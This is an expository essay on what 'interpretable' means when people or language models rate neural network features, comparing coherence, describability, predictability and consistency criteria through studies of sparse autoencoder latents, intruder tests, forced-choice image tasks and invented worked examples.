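# What "interpretable" means when people rate the features of neural networks

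## What raters are shown and the four things they may be asked

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a neural network in terms a person can follow. A neural network is a program built from many small numerical units, usually arranged in layers, that learns its behaviour from data rather than following rules someone wrote. One common way to study a network is to take a single unit, collect the inputs that switch it on, and ask a person whether the unit is interpretable. Researchers have put this question to themselves, to colleagues and, increasingly, to language models standing in for people, but they have not always meant the same thing by "interpretable".

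The obvious unit to start with is the neuron, which outputs a number, its activation, for every input. A high activation means a strong response. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), so each of its neurons has one activation per token. Many neurons don't respond to just one recognisable thing, which makes a network harder to understand. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they call a unit that responds to one concept monosemantic.

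A leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. On this hypothesis a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and it manages this by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. The concepts are there, but nobody will find them by looking at neurons one at a time. The sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding the combinations. It is a second network, and researchers train it on the activations of the first. It takes the activation vector (the list of all the neurons' activations at one token) and rewrites it as a weighted sum of directions:

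$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **x** is the activation vector, **b** is a fixed offset, and each **d**ᵢ is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the neurons. Each i is one latent, and its activation, fᵢ(**x**), measures how much of that pattern is present. Activations are never negative, and they are called "sparse" because nearly all of them are zero on any one token. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *DECODE* that typically under 1% of latents are active, and that an autoencoder usually has 16,384 to 262,144 latents. Bricken and colleagues started from a layer of 512 neurons and focused on an autoencoder with 4,096 latents.

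Most papers call a latent a "feature", which suggests that it is already known to stand for something. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) warn in a footnote to *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a learned feature, as they use the term, is not necessarily interpretable. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding the activation vector accurately and for using few latents, and neither reward depends on whether the latents mean anything, so someone has to examine them afterwards. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had no metric they trusted more than human judgement. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, still regard human evaluation as the gold standard, and accept language models as raters only so far as their judgements agree with people's.

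### The page in front of the rater

A rater usually works from a page about one latent. The page mainly shows activating examples, which are short passages on which the latent's activation is above zero (researchers say that the latent "fires"), with the active tokens highlighted. The rater looks for what the examples have in common. Kim and colleagues give two easy cases. A latent that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" has to do with mathematics, and one that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" has to do with typos. Without highlighting, a rater reading one of the 32-token passages that Paulo and Belrose use might not guess that the latent fired on a single misspelt word.

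In one procedure for image models, participants look at the images that activate a neuron most and least, then decide which of two new images also activates it strongly. Borowski and colleagues pioneered this procedure, and *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes it.

The page that Bricken and colleagues built also shows how the latent affects the model's output. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a higher score makes that token a likelier continuation. An active latent raises some of these scores and lowers others, and these changes are called its logit effects. One latent in their study fires on DNA sequences, and the tokens it raises most are runs of nucleotide letters such as AGT and GCC. Logit effects show a rater what a latent does once it is active, which the activating examples don't show. The page includes ablations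 too, in which the researchers rerun a passage with the latent set to zero and underline the tokens that the model then predicts better or worse.

Another aid is a histogram of how often the latent fires at each strength. Bricken and colleagues plot one for each latent they study in detail, and break it down by whether the text fits their hypothesis. For a latent that responds to Arabic script, 98% of the tokens with an activation above 5 are in Arabic script, compared with 25% of the tokens where the latent is barely active.

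Because of that gap, it matters which activating examples raters see. A latent may have many thousands, and the easiest choice is to show those with the highest activations. Bricken and colleagues came to see this as a weakness of their earlier work, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their top examples and respond to unrelated material only at lower activations. The remedy is to sample from several activation ranges, which are commonly defined in one of two ways.

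Bricken and colleagues divide the scale from zero to the latent's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals. Paulo and Belrose use deciles, ranking the activating examples by strength and cutting the ranking into ten groups of equal size. The two methods can produce very different pages for raters. If most of a latent's activations are weak and a few are very strong, intervals give most of the page to the few strong examples, while deciles give most of it to the weak majority. Zhang and Wang (2026) note in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that a single extreme activation can also stretch the equal intervals, so that examples of quite different strength fall into the same one.

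### Four criteria

Researchers who put such a page in front of a rater may be asking about any of four things.

1. Coherence: do the activating examples visibly belong together? The rater needs no words for what they share. Paulo and Belrose call a latent interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell activating from non-activating examples.
2. Describability: can the rater state in a short label what the examples share? The person who reads the examples also writes the label, and nobody has to try it out on fresh text.
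3. Predictability: can someone who has only the label tell where the latent will fire on new inputs? The score in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) is of this kind. A language model writes a description and then predicts which held-out passages activate the latent.
4. Consistency across strengths: does the same label fit weak, middling and strong activations? Bricken and colleagues had their annotator score each interval separately against one overall hypothesis.

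All four concern what makes the latent fire. Whether its logit effects should count as well is a separate dispute.

The criteria agree when a latent is clean but can disagree when it is less tidy. If a latent fires on every misspelt word and nothing else, its examples belong together, "typos" describes them, and that label predicts new cases and holds at any activation strength.

### An invented latent

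The latent in this example and all the numbers are invented. A collection of a million short passages includes 1,600 recipes and 2,000 chemistry procedures (such as "dissolve 5 g of the salt in 50 ml of water"). The latent fires on 400 of the recipes, with activations from 2 to 11. It stays at zero on the other 1,200, though a reader can see no difference between the two groups. It also fires on 600 of the chemistry procedures, always with an activation below 2, and on nothing else.

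Whether raters call the feature coherent can depend on which examples they see together. Its 1,000 activating passages are divided by activation strength into ten deciles of 100. The six weakest deciles contain only chemistry and the four strongest only recipes. A rater who sees one decile at a time will call the feature coherent, since a stray football report would stand out in any of them. When the examples come from all strengths together, raters may disagree. Recipes and laboratory procedures both involve measuring, heating and stirring, so one rater may see a single family and another may see two separate subjects.

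Describability is easy to judge if the page holds only top examples, because the rater can just write "recipes." A rater who also sees the weak examples has a harder choice. "Recipes" leaves out more than half of what makes the latent fire. "Instructions for mixing measured substances" covers everything, but it is so broad that readers will expect the latent to fire on the 1,200 recipes it misses. Whether the broad label names one concept or hides two depends on how coarse a concept may be, and Zhang and Wang point out that evidence for monosemanticity always depends on the level of detail the researcher has chosen.

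Whether a latent is judged predictable depends on what the test contains. For example, a second person might receive the label "recipes" and 100 new passages, 50 of which activate the latent, and take the label literally.

- If the activating passages come from the strongest decile and the others come at random from the rest of the collection, she will get about 100 right. Passages picked at random are almost never recipes, so the ones that the latent misses don't turn up.
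- If the activating passages come from the whole range, about 30 of the 50 will be chemistry. She will get those wrong, and her score drops to 70.
- If, in addition, 25 of the non-activating passages are recipes on which the latent stays at zero, she will get those wrong too. Her score is now 45, which is worse than tossing a coin.

The latent and the label are the same in all three tests. Two separate faults lower the score: poor specificity and poor sensitivity, to use Bricken and colleagues' terms. Specificity is how often the labelled concept is present when the latent is active, which here is 400 times in 1,000, or 40%. Sensitivity is how often the latent is active when the concept is present, which here is 400 times in 1,600, or 25%. The second test reveals only the poor specificity, so the third is needed to reveal the poor sensitivity.

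With the label "recipes", the latent fails on consistency across strengths, but how badly depends on how the ranges are drawn. With 11 intervals, each one unit wide, the label fits all but the lowest two. With deciles, it fits four of the ten. A researcher who reports the share of ranges that fit the label could therefore correctly give this latent either 82% or 40%.

### An open question since 2024

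Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) wrote that there was "no consensus on how to gauge" whether a learned feature is interpretable, and asked their raters to answer yes, maybe or no. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by much the same team, called the assessment of feature quality "an open research question". It kept the three answers but changed the question. In the first study, raters decided whether there was an explanation of the latent's behaviour, in particular for its highest activating examples. In the second, they saw examples from the full range of activations and decided whether the latent was mostly monosemantic. The recipe latent could reasonably get a yes in the first study and a no in the second.

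A year later Paulo and Belrose found only "weak consensus about which benchmarks to use", and papers from 2026 have, if anything, added more meanings. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), on image models, defines interpretability as alignment between latents and concepts that people have annotated. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) lists three existing measures of monosemanticity and adds another. Kim and colleagues trace the underlying difficulty to the lack of a correct explanation for any latent to check a label against. The available metrics are substitutes for that explanation, and because they test different aspects of a label, they can disagree about the same one.

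The sharpest complaint, from Zhang and Wang, is about predictability. They argue that a label-based test measures whether someone can put a latent's concepts into words, not how many concepts there are. A latent that responds to five unrelated things can score as well as a monosemantic one if its label lists all five. The recipe latent supports their view. Changing its label to "recipes or chemistry procedures" raises the second person's score in the middle test from 70 to about 100, even though the latent still responds to both.

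## The examples belong together

A test of coherence doesn't use labels, so nobody can raise a latent's score by writing a longer one.

Paulo and Belrose make the fullest case for this criterion. For them, an intuitive grasp of a latent's meaning is enough. They object that label-based scores mix up the clarity of the latent with the quality of the label, which depends on the examples its writer saw and, if the writer is a language model, on the wording of the prompt. When the score is low, the researcher can't tell whether the latent was obscure or the label was clumsy. They also doubt that every meaning fits into a short phrase. People can often recognise a composer from a few bars without being able to say how, and a latent might be just as clear and just as hard to describe.

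Jedryszek and Crook (2026) make similar distinctions in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. They ask whether a latent is coherent, whether anyone can describe it, and whether the description predicts anything. They write that researchers routinely conflate these questions.

### The intruder test

Paulo and Belrose turned their definition into a game of odd one out, based on a 2009 test by Chang and colleagues. That test took a group of words that a statistical model had assigned to one topic, added a stray word, and asked people which one didn't belong. Paulo and Belrose use passages instead of single words because many latents fire on several tokens in the same passage. One round works as follows.

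1. The researchers pick one of the latent's ten deciles at random and draw four activating examples from it, each 32 tokens long.
2. They add one intruder, a passage on which this latent stays at zero. It comes from a pool of passages that activate other latents.
3. They highlight the active tokens in the four genuine examples. In the intruder they highlight tokens at random, about as many as in an average genuine example, so that it doesn't stand out for having none.
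4. The rater sees all five passages and names the intruder. She doesn't know the decile, and she has no description of the latent. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The latent's score is the share of rounds that the rater gets right, averaged over the deciles.

Paulo and Belrose did the human rating themselves. They tested 56 latents from autoencoders trained on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They mixed up the order so that they rarely saw the same latent several times in a row and had less chance to learn its pattern. Their mean accuracy was 65%, and it was higher for strong activations than for weak ones. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven.

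These results support the main claim, since the raters did far better than chance without labels. The scores of individual latents are less certain because the raters saw only 10 to 20 rounds for most of them. With 20 rounds, a latent whose true accuracy is 65% could easily score 55% or 75%. The average is therefore more reliable than the share of latents in any one band. The raters had also designed the test, so they knew what sort of pattern a latent might follow.

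Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model, took the same test. Its scores ranked the latents in much the same order as the human scores (a correlation of 0.85) but were mostly lower. A latent that a language model rates as incoherent may therefore seem coherent to a person.

### Forced choice between two images

Researchers who study image models had tested coherence in a similar way some years earlier. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) studied units in Inception V1, a network that classifies photographs. Each unit was a feature map, a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in an image. Participants saw nine reference images from each end of the unit's activation range and chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. For participants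 without a technical background, the researchers described the activating images as the "favorite images" of a computer program.

With two options, guessing is right half the time. In the first experiment, ten participants judged 45 feature maps. They chose correctly in 92% of rounds when the reference images were photographs, and in 82% when they were synthetic images that an algorithm had generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Without reference images they were close to chance, so the right answer wasn't simply the more striking picture.

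A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 feature maps, showed how much the result depends on seeing a set of examples. Accuracy with photographs was 91% when participants saw nine images of each sort, but 73% when they saw only one strongly activating image. Experts did no better than lay participants. This somewhat supports Paulo and Belrose's choice of raters, although choosing between two photographs is easier than comparing five passages of text.

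Borowski and colleagues also found that the easy feature maps tended to show clear shapes or parts of objects, while the difficult ones had varied reference images or followed no concept that people have. The researchers report that participants' correct answers often surprised them and that they couldn't explain them. Someone who holds the coherence view would expect this, because people can recognise a pattern that nobody has named. A sceptic could reply that the participants may have been using some cue other than the one that drives the unit.

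Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the procedure on a much larger scale in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, and called the share of correct answers a unit's "interpretability score". They tested 767 units from nine image models, using workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers gave more than 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. The researchers asked which set of reference images fitted the new image better, so workers did not have to think about what the unit was for. All nine models scored about 80% with photographs.

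*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) likewise treats a unit as more interpretable when people pick its images more easily. It puts the cost of the Mechanical Turk study at $12,000 and proposes replacing the participants with a model that imitates their choices.

The 80% figure comes from the easiest version of the task. Borowski and colleagues took the two new images from opposite extremes of a unit's activations because they wanted an upper bound on how well people could do. Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder for two of their models by keeping the same reference images but taking the new images from slightly less extreme positions, starting with the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Even this small change made accuracy fall sharply, and with synthetic reference images it fell almost to chance. A unit's score on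 the easy version was also a poor guide to how far its accuracy would drop. People who could recognise the images at a unit's two extremes still understood little of its behaviour in between.

A participant can also choose correctly while misunderstanding why the images belong together. Zimmermann and colleagues describe a unit that responds to feathers. Nearly all its top photographs would show birds, so it would be hard to tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks, claws or blue sky. A participant who thinks it responds to birds would still choose correctly in almost every round.

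The scores from forced choice and from the intruder test aren't directly comparable, because the odds of a lucky guess differ. We can roughly correct for this by assuming that a rater either knows the answer or guesses blindly. Then a score of 80% in forced choice means she knows the answer in 60% of rounds, and 65% in the intruder test means she knows it in 56%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to about 4, though the two studies still differ in their models, materials and raters.

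### Which of two units is more focused

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) asked annotators for a comparison instead of a prediction. The annotators saw two grids, each holding the 16 images that activate one unit most, and answered the question "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" Some units were neurons from CLIP, a model that links images with text, and others were latents from autoencoders trained on CLIP or a similar model. On Mechanical Turk, 71 annotators judged 1,000 pairs of units. Each pair received three answers, and the majority decided the result.

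The study was meant to check an automatic measure, the MonoSemanticity score. To compute it, the researchers run a large set of images through an image encoder, a separate network that turns each image into a list of numbers, and measure how similar the lists are for every pair of images. The unit's score is the average similarity, with more weight given to pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly.

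Annotators agreed with the score in 79% of cases. Agreement was about 56%, barely above chance, when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and it rose steadily as the gap widened. For gaps between 0.8 and 0.9, the paper reports 93.5% in its text but 100% in its table.

The better of two units may still be muddled, so the annotators' answers can rank units but can't show how many are interpretable. The question also combines whether the images look similar with whether they focus on the same thing, and these two standards can conflict. One of the highest-scoring units in the study responds to close-up pictures of koalas, and its images meet both standards. A unit that responded to wheels on prams, lorries and steam engines would be just as focused, but its images would look less alike, and an annotator might well prefer the koala unit.

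The automatic score also tends to be higher for narrow concepts. Pach and colleagues trained one autoencoder on photographs of species, using a method that sorts latents into five nested groups from coarse to fine. The average score rose from 0.06 in the coarsest group to 0.24 in the finest. Some of the coarse latents may be muddled, but a latent that responds to a whole class of animals would also score low because its images vary.

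The size of the score also depends heavily on the encoder. In Pach and colleagues' results, the neurons in CLIP's last layer average 0.01 with one encoder and 0.48 with another. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* explains that this happens because some encoders give similar lists of numbers to almost all images. The average similarity between two images is 0.52 for CLIP but 0.07 for another encoder, DINOv3. The paper proposes a measure that needs no encoder and counts two images as alike if they activate many of the same latents.

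It gives an example in which the two measures disagree. One latent's top images mix islands with musical instruments, while another's mix animals, textures, boats and food. The encoder-based score is about 0.3 for both, but slightly higher for the second, more mixed latent. On the new measure, the first scores 0.12 and the second 0.05. That order seems more sensible, though no human raters took part.

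### A latent with two meanings

A latent that responds to both islands and musical instruments could do well in the intruder test, even though the two don't belong together. An idealised calculation gives an estimate of its score.

Suppose that a latent fires on passages about tennis and passages about volcanoes, that the two are equally common among its activating examples, and that the intruder is about something else. The rater recognises the subject of every passage but knows nothing about the latent. She picks the passage whose subject no other passage shares, and if there are two such passages, she chooses between them at random. The four activating examples can all be on one subject, split three to one, or split evenly.

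- They all share one subject (probability 1/8). Only the intruder looks alone, and she is right.
- They split two and two (probability 3/8). She sees two pairs and one leftover passage, and she is right again.
- They split three and one (probability 1/2). The single example looks as lonely as the intruder, so she is right half the time.

Her expected accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 1+\tfrac{3}{8}\cdot 1+\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}=\tfrac{3}{4}$$

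So a latent with two unrelated meanings scores 75%, which is 10 points above the average in Paulo and Belrose's human results. An even mix is also the hardest case. If nine tenths of the examples were about tennis, the expected accuracy would be 85%. Under the same assumptions, accuracy falls only gradually as the number of equally common meanings grows:

| Unrelated meanings | Expected accuracy |
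|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 4 | 46% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 6 | 36% |

Real raters overlook things, which would lower these figures, but other features of the real test would raise them. A rater who sees the same latent several times may notice that it has two subjects, and then a single volcano among three tennis matches no longer misleads her. Drawing all four examples from one decile can also hide the second subject. Each decile of the recipe latent, for example, holds a single subject, so its expected accuracy is 100%.

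Paulo and Belrose could accept all of this. Their definition requires that a person can tell activating from non-activating examples, and someone who has learned "tennis and volcanoes" can do that. A high score would then correctly show that the latent meets their definition, but it would be a mistake to read it as evidence of monosemanticity, because the rater can pick out the intruder by seeing that it belongs with none of the other four examples, without seeing those four as belonging together. Paulo and Belrose come closer to testing for a single meaning in a variant where the intruder activates the same latent at a different strength.

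Forced choice is even more lenient. The chance that all nine strongly activating reference images share a subject is 1 in 256, so they would almost always include both tennis and volcanoes. The participant will then find a match whichever subject the new image shows, so her expected accuracy is close to 100%. The comparison in Pach and colleagues' study is much stricter on this point, because a grid that mixes tennis with volcanoes should lose to almost any grid with one clear subject.

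### How the intruder and the pass mark change the verdict

Jedryszek and Crook applied the intruder test to Boltz-1, an open-source model that predicts protein structures, and their results show how much the verdict depends on the set-up. Each position in a protein's chain of amino acids is called a residue. Each example in their test is a stretch of 33 residues, with the ones that activate the latent marked. The only rater was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged 141 latents over 24 to 54 rounds each.

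Marks can give the intruder away if researchers place them carelessly. Jedryszek and Crook found that when they marked the right number of residues in the intruder but chose the positions at random, a simple rule could pick it out in 80% of rounds from the positions of the marks alone. Each genuine stretch is centred on the residue where the latent fires most strongly, so its middle residue is marked, while the intruder's usually isn't. Jedryszek and Crook avoided this by copying the marks from another genuine example of the same latent, which reduced the rule's accuracy to chance. Paulo and Belrose also highlight random tokens in their intruders. Whether this helped their raters spot the intruder would depend on where the active tokens tend to fall in a passage.

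What the intruder contains matters even more, because a rater can only use what the genuine examples share and the intruder lacks. In the protein study, this difference was mostly the type of amino acid. Claude found the intruder in 34% of rounds, while a rule that only compared the marked amino acids found it in 36%. Of the 17 latents that passed with Claude as judge, 16 also passed with this rule.

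In 150 rounds, the intruder's marked residues happened to be mostly the same amino acid as those in the genuine examples. Claude's accuracy in these rounds was 15%, no better than guessing. Jedryszek and Crook accept that a latent can be interpretable simply because it responds to one amino acid. But a pass gives little evidence that the judge has recognised anything about the residue's surroundings or function, and their prompt had told Claude to consider the type of amino acid first. They recommend matching intruders to the genuine examples by amino acid to test for something subtler.

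The recipe latent shows the same problem in ordinary text. When the intruder is a football report, the rater can easily spot it among four recipes that activate the latent. If the intruder is instead one of the 1,200 recipes on which the latent stays at zero, the rater can only guess, even though the four activating examples are the same.

A low score can also reflect a fault in the set-up. Jedryszek and Crook tested their judge, Claude, on 20 latents that each follow a single amino acid, where the right answer should be obvious. When they limited Claude to 16 tokens of output, its accuracy was 17%, and these latents looked completely incoherent. Its accuracy was 97% with 512 tokens.

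Even when everyone agrees on the scores, researchers have to decide how high a latent must score to count as interpretable. Jedryszek and Crook required an accuracy of at least 0.5, which they call deliberately conservative, and 17 of the 141 latents (12%) reached it. They also found that 61 latents (43%) beat chance by a statistically significant margin. At the median of 42 rounds per latent, 14 correct answers (one third) are enough for significance. The accuracy needed falls towards 20% as the number of rounds grows, so a researcher who runs more rounds may end up with more "interpretable" latents from the same autoencoder.

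Neither threshold rules out polysemantic latents. In the idealised calculation, a latent with three unrelated meanings would be expected to pass the 0.5 threshold, and one with six would usually pass the significance test. The 0.5 threshold can also exclude meaningful latents. One latent in the protein study had an accuracy of 0.42, significantly better than chance but too low to count as interpretable. It fires mainly on histidine and cysteine, two amino acids that can hold a zinc atom in place. When it fires on one of them, that residue is about six times as likely to be a known zinc-binding site as histidines and cysteines in general.

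## A rater can say what it is in a short label

In the protein study, the latent that fires on histidine and cysteine fell below the 0.5 threshold, but a biologist could still describe it. She might label it "amino acids that can hold a zinc atom" and send that label to a colleague who has never seen the latent's examples. The argument for describability is that researchers can use such labels.

The most basic use of a label is to tell other people what a rater has found. A listener who recognises a composer without being able to say how has learned something real, but nobody else can use it. An autoencoder has thousands of latents, so no one person will study them all. A team can pool its findings only if its members write them down.

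A label is also a claim that other people can try to refute. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tried to refute the label of a latent from an attention layer, the part of a language model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The latent fires on a token that came just before "board" earlier in the passage. In "blackboard: shared black", for example, it fires on the second "black", where "board" is a reasonable prediction for the next token.

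The researchers could rule out two rival descriptions because they had put each one into words. If the latent responded to repetition in general, it would fire throughout a random sequence of tokens that appears twice, but it fired only where "board" was due to repeat. If it responded whenever the model predicted "board", it would fire at the end of "In the classroom, the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", but it fired there only when they added a chalkboard earlier in the sentence.

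Labels also let researchers explain what a model does. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) traced the latents that help a small language model, Pythia-70M, choose a verb after a phrase like "The athlete that the managers like". The model has to pick "does" over "do" even though the nearest noun is plural. Some latents detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, others detect where the intervening clause begins or ends, and others promote one form of the verb. Put in order, the labels describe a procedure that a reader can follow. The explanation is incomplete because the 86 components it covers account for only about a fifth of the model's performance on the task.

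Marks and colleagues also used human judgements of latents to repair a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses in short biographies, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then judged which of the latents behind its decisions were irrelevant to the task, and the researchers switched those off. On balanced test data, the classifier's accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. The share of its answers that matched the subject's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

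This is good evidence that human descriptions can be useful, because people can't judge a latent irrelevant to a profession without knowing roughly what it responds to. But rough knowledge is enough for this task, since the judgment would be the same whether the latent responded to women's names or to female pronouns.

### The questions that raters answered

Researchers have used quite different words to require that a feature be describable. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) applied this requirement to neurons. It reported that changing one of the mathematical functions inside a language model made more of its neurons interpretable, meaning that they seemed to "respond to an articulable property of the input". According to the abstract, raters judged this "on quick investigation", in randomised and blinded experiments. There were apparently three raters, according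 to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary on the forum LessWrong.

An articulable property is one that somebody could put into words, but a rater taking a quick look is more likely to notice properties that come to mind easily. The "board" latent might well fail a quick look, because a rater in a hurry would see "black" highlighted and no obvious reason for it.

In their study of Gated autoencoders, a variant design, Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked raters to write down their explanation of each latent, if they had one, before choosing Yes, Maybe or No. Five people rated 150 latents from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B. Only one person rated each latent, so the study shows whether someone could write a label, but not whether a second person would have written the same one or understood it.

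To compare two kinds of autoencoder, the researchers counted No as 0, Maybe as 1 and Yes as 2. The Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, which the researchers considered inconclusive. A gap of that size could mean that 13 in every 100 latents were rated one step higher. The average doesn't show whether that step was from no label to a doubtful one or from a doubtful label to a good one.

The follow-up study, on a design called JumpReLU, used nearly the same set-up. Five raters gave 405 ratings and again wrote a short explanation where they could. But this time Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked whether each latent was "mostly monosemantic", and they charted the answers as "feature interpretability".

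This is why the recipe latent could get a Yes in the first study and a No in the second. The label "recipes or chemistry procedures" explains the latent, but it is also a reason to say that the latent isn't mostly monosemantic. Treating the JumpReLU chart as a count of the latents that people could explain may therefore give too low a figure.

Kissane and colleagues set a stricter standard. Two of them inspected 30 randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder, looking for a clear explanation of each latent's behaviour. For each one, they saw the top 20 examples, a sample of weaker examples, the logit effects and the earlier tokens that had contributed most to the activation. Seeing those tokens would help a rater connect the second "black" with the earlier "blackboard".

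They describe their bar as relatively high. A clear pattern should run through all 20 top examples and the weaker ones too. On average, 80% of the latents from the language model GPT-2 Small passed, excluding dead latents, which didn't fire once in 100,000 inputs.

The two raters expected that they would sometimes be too confident about a polysemantic latent and sometimes miss an abstract pattern that was hard to spot on the page. So a No means only that the rater found no clear label on that page. A more patient rater, or one looking at a different page, might still find one.

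Marks and colleagues asked raters for a written description and two ratings from 0 to 100, one for interpretability and one for semantic complexity. Without the separate complexity scale, a rater might mark a feature down for having a complicated meaning, even if that meaning is clear. They call their raters crowdworkers, but recruited them from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI safety.

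Raters gave random neurons an average interpretability score of 32.6 and random latents 52.8. The 30 latents that most influenced the classifier of professors and nurses averaged 81.5. The average of 52.8 could come from latents that all seemed half clear or from a mixture of obvious and baffling ones. The high score for the classifier's latents fits with how useful people's judgements were in repairing the classifier, though it may just reflect that biographies involve subjects that are easy to name.

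The written descriptions also showed that raters tended to name a subject, such as "text about politics", and overlook grammar, such as a latent firing on plural nouns. A rater could give such a latent 90 out of 100 while misunderstanding what makes it fire. Marks and colleagues could notice this only because they had asked for descriptions as well as scores, which is a reason to have raters write descriptions.

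*From Input to Output* (2026) gave raters a finished description to judge. An automated system first described what activates each latent, what the latent does to the model's output, and how the two are connected. Two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders then each rated 40 latents, using five-point scales for how well the description fitted the inputs, how well it fitted the outputs, and how plausible the whole account was. A plausibility rating of 4 or more counted as a pass. The system also scored its own accounts, and with the same cut-off its pass-or-fail results matched one rater's on 38 latents and the other's on 37.

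Raters may find it easier to recognise a plausible label than to think of one, so this procedure could help them label latents whose pattern is hard to spot. But a rater who is given an explanation may see how each example fits it and never look for a better one. Writing a label from scratch partly avoids this problem.

The recipe latent shows how much the wording can matter. Its strongest 40% of activating examples are recipes and the rest are chemistry procedures, so the likely verdicts are these:

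| Study | What raters decide | Likely verdict on the recipe latent |
|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | Does it respond to something that can be put into words, on a quick look? | Yes, if the quick look covers mainly top examples |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Gated | Is there an explanation, particularly for the top examples? | Yes |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, JumpReLU | Is it mostly monosemantic? | Probably No |
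| Kissane and colleagues | Is there a clear explanation, for weaker examples too? | Probably No |
| Marks and colleagues | How interpretable is it, from 0 to 100? | High or middling, depending on how much chemistry the page includes |
| *From Input to Output* | How well does a finished description fit, from 1 to 5? | For the inputs, low with "recipes" and high with "recipes or chemistry procedures" |

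### Vague labels and "A or B" labels

Writing a label tests whether a rater can find words that fit the examples in front of her. Usually, nobody then tests the label on new inputs. Kissane and colleagues tested labels this way for a few latents, such as the "board" one, but separately from the ratings behind their 80% figure. In the JumpReLU study, a language model made predictions from labels, but it had written those labels itself, using the same passages it then made predictions about.

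A page of activating examples can show a rater that a label is too narrow, because some of the examples won't fit it. But the page leaves out inputs that match the label and leave the latent at zero, so the rater can't tell from it when a label is too broad.

Take an invented latent that fires on 500 passages, all about people losing their jobs. The whole collection has a million passages, of which 400,000 are about people in some way and 800 are about people losing their jobs. "Text about people" fits every activating example, and so does "people losing their jobs". Both labels therefore have a specificity of 100%. Their sensitivities are very different:

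$$\frac{500}{800}=62.5\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{500}{400{,}000}=0.125\%$$

Someone who had only the vague label would expect the latent to fire on 399,500 passages where it doesn't. Most raters would avoid this label because they know that a lot of text is about people. Choosing between "legal text" and "legal text about leases" is harder, because few people know how common each is in the model's data.

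One way to catch some vague labels is to check whether a model can pick the right label from several candidates. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) describes such a test for the 100 latents that scored highest on an automatic measure of monosemanticity. From each latent's top 20 images, the researchers chose five that were as unlike one another as possible, and a model that handles both images and text wrote a description of them. Using varied images makes it harder to settle on a label that fits only some of what the latent responds to. A separate copy of the model then saw the same images and had to pick that description from five candidates.

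If all five candidates were as vague as "a scan of the body", the judge could only guess and would be right 20% of the time. But the judge could still pick a vague description over four specific ones by rejecting those for naming the wrong organ. The judge also sees the same images that the description was based on, so a correct choice doesn't show that the description fits other images.

As Zhang and Wang pointed out, an "A or B" label can do well on new inputs even though the latent has more than one meaning. Requiring a short label doesn't help much, since "recipes or chemistry procedures" has only four words and "tennis and volcanoes" has three. A standard based on description length would have to be more subtle than a word limit.

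An "or" in a label doesn't prove that a latent is polysemantic, however. A rater who knows no biochemistry would probably label the zinc latent "histidine or cysteine", which would make it seem to have two meanings, but the biologist's label is a single description of the same activations. How short a label can be also depends on what its readers know. Kissane and colleagues describe the "board" latent in four words, "I previously preceded board", but most people would need a paragraph of explanation to understand them.

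A researcher who wants to know how many meanings a latent has would therefore do better to ask raters that separately. The rater could write the most accurate label she can, with an "or" if necessary, and then say whether the parts belong to one concept. This would at least distinguish a latent that nobody can explain from one that a rater can explain well as a mixture.

### A theme and a score at the same time

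Some researchers have recently asked language models for both. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a model that links images with text. They computed directions from the model's weights, rather than using latents, and described each direction with a weighted list of phrases. One list contains "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which have little in common except the number two.

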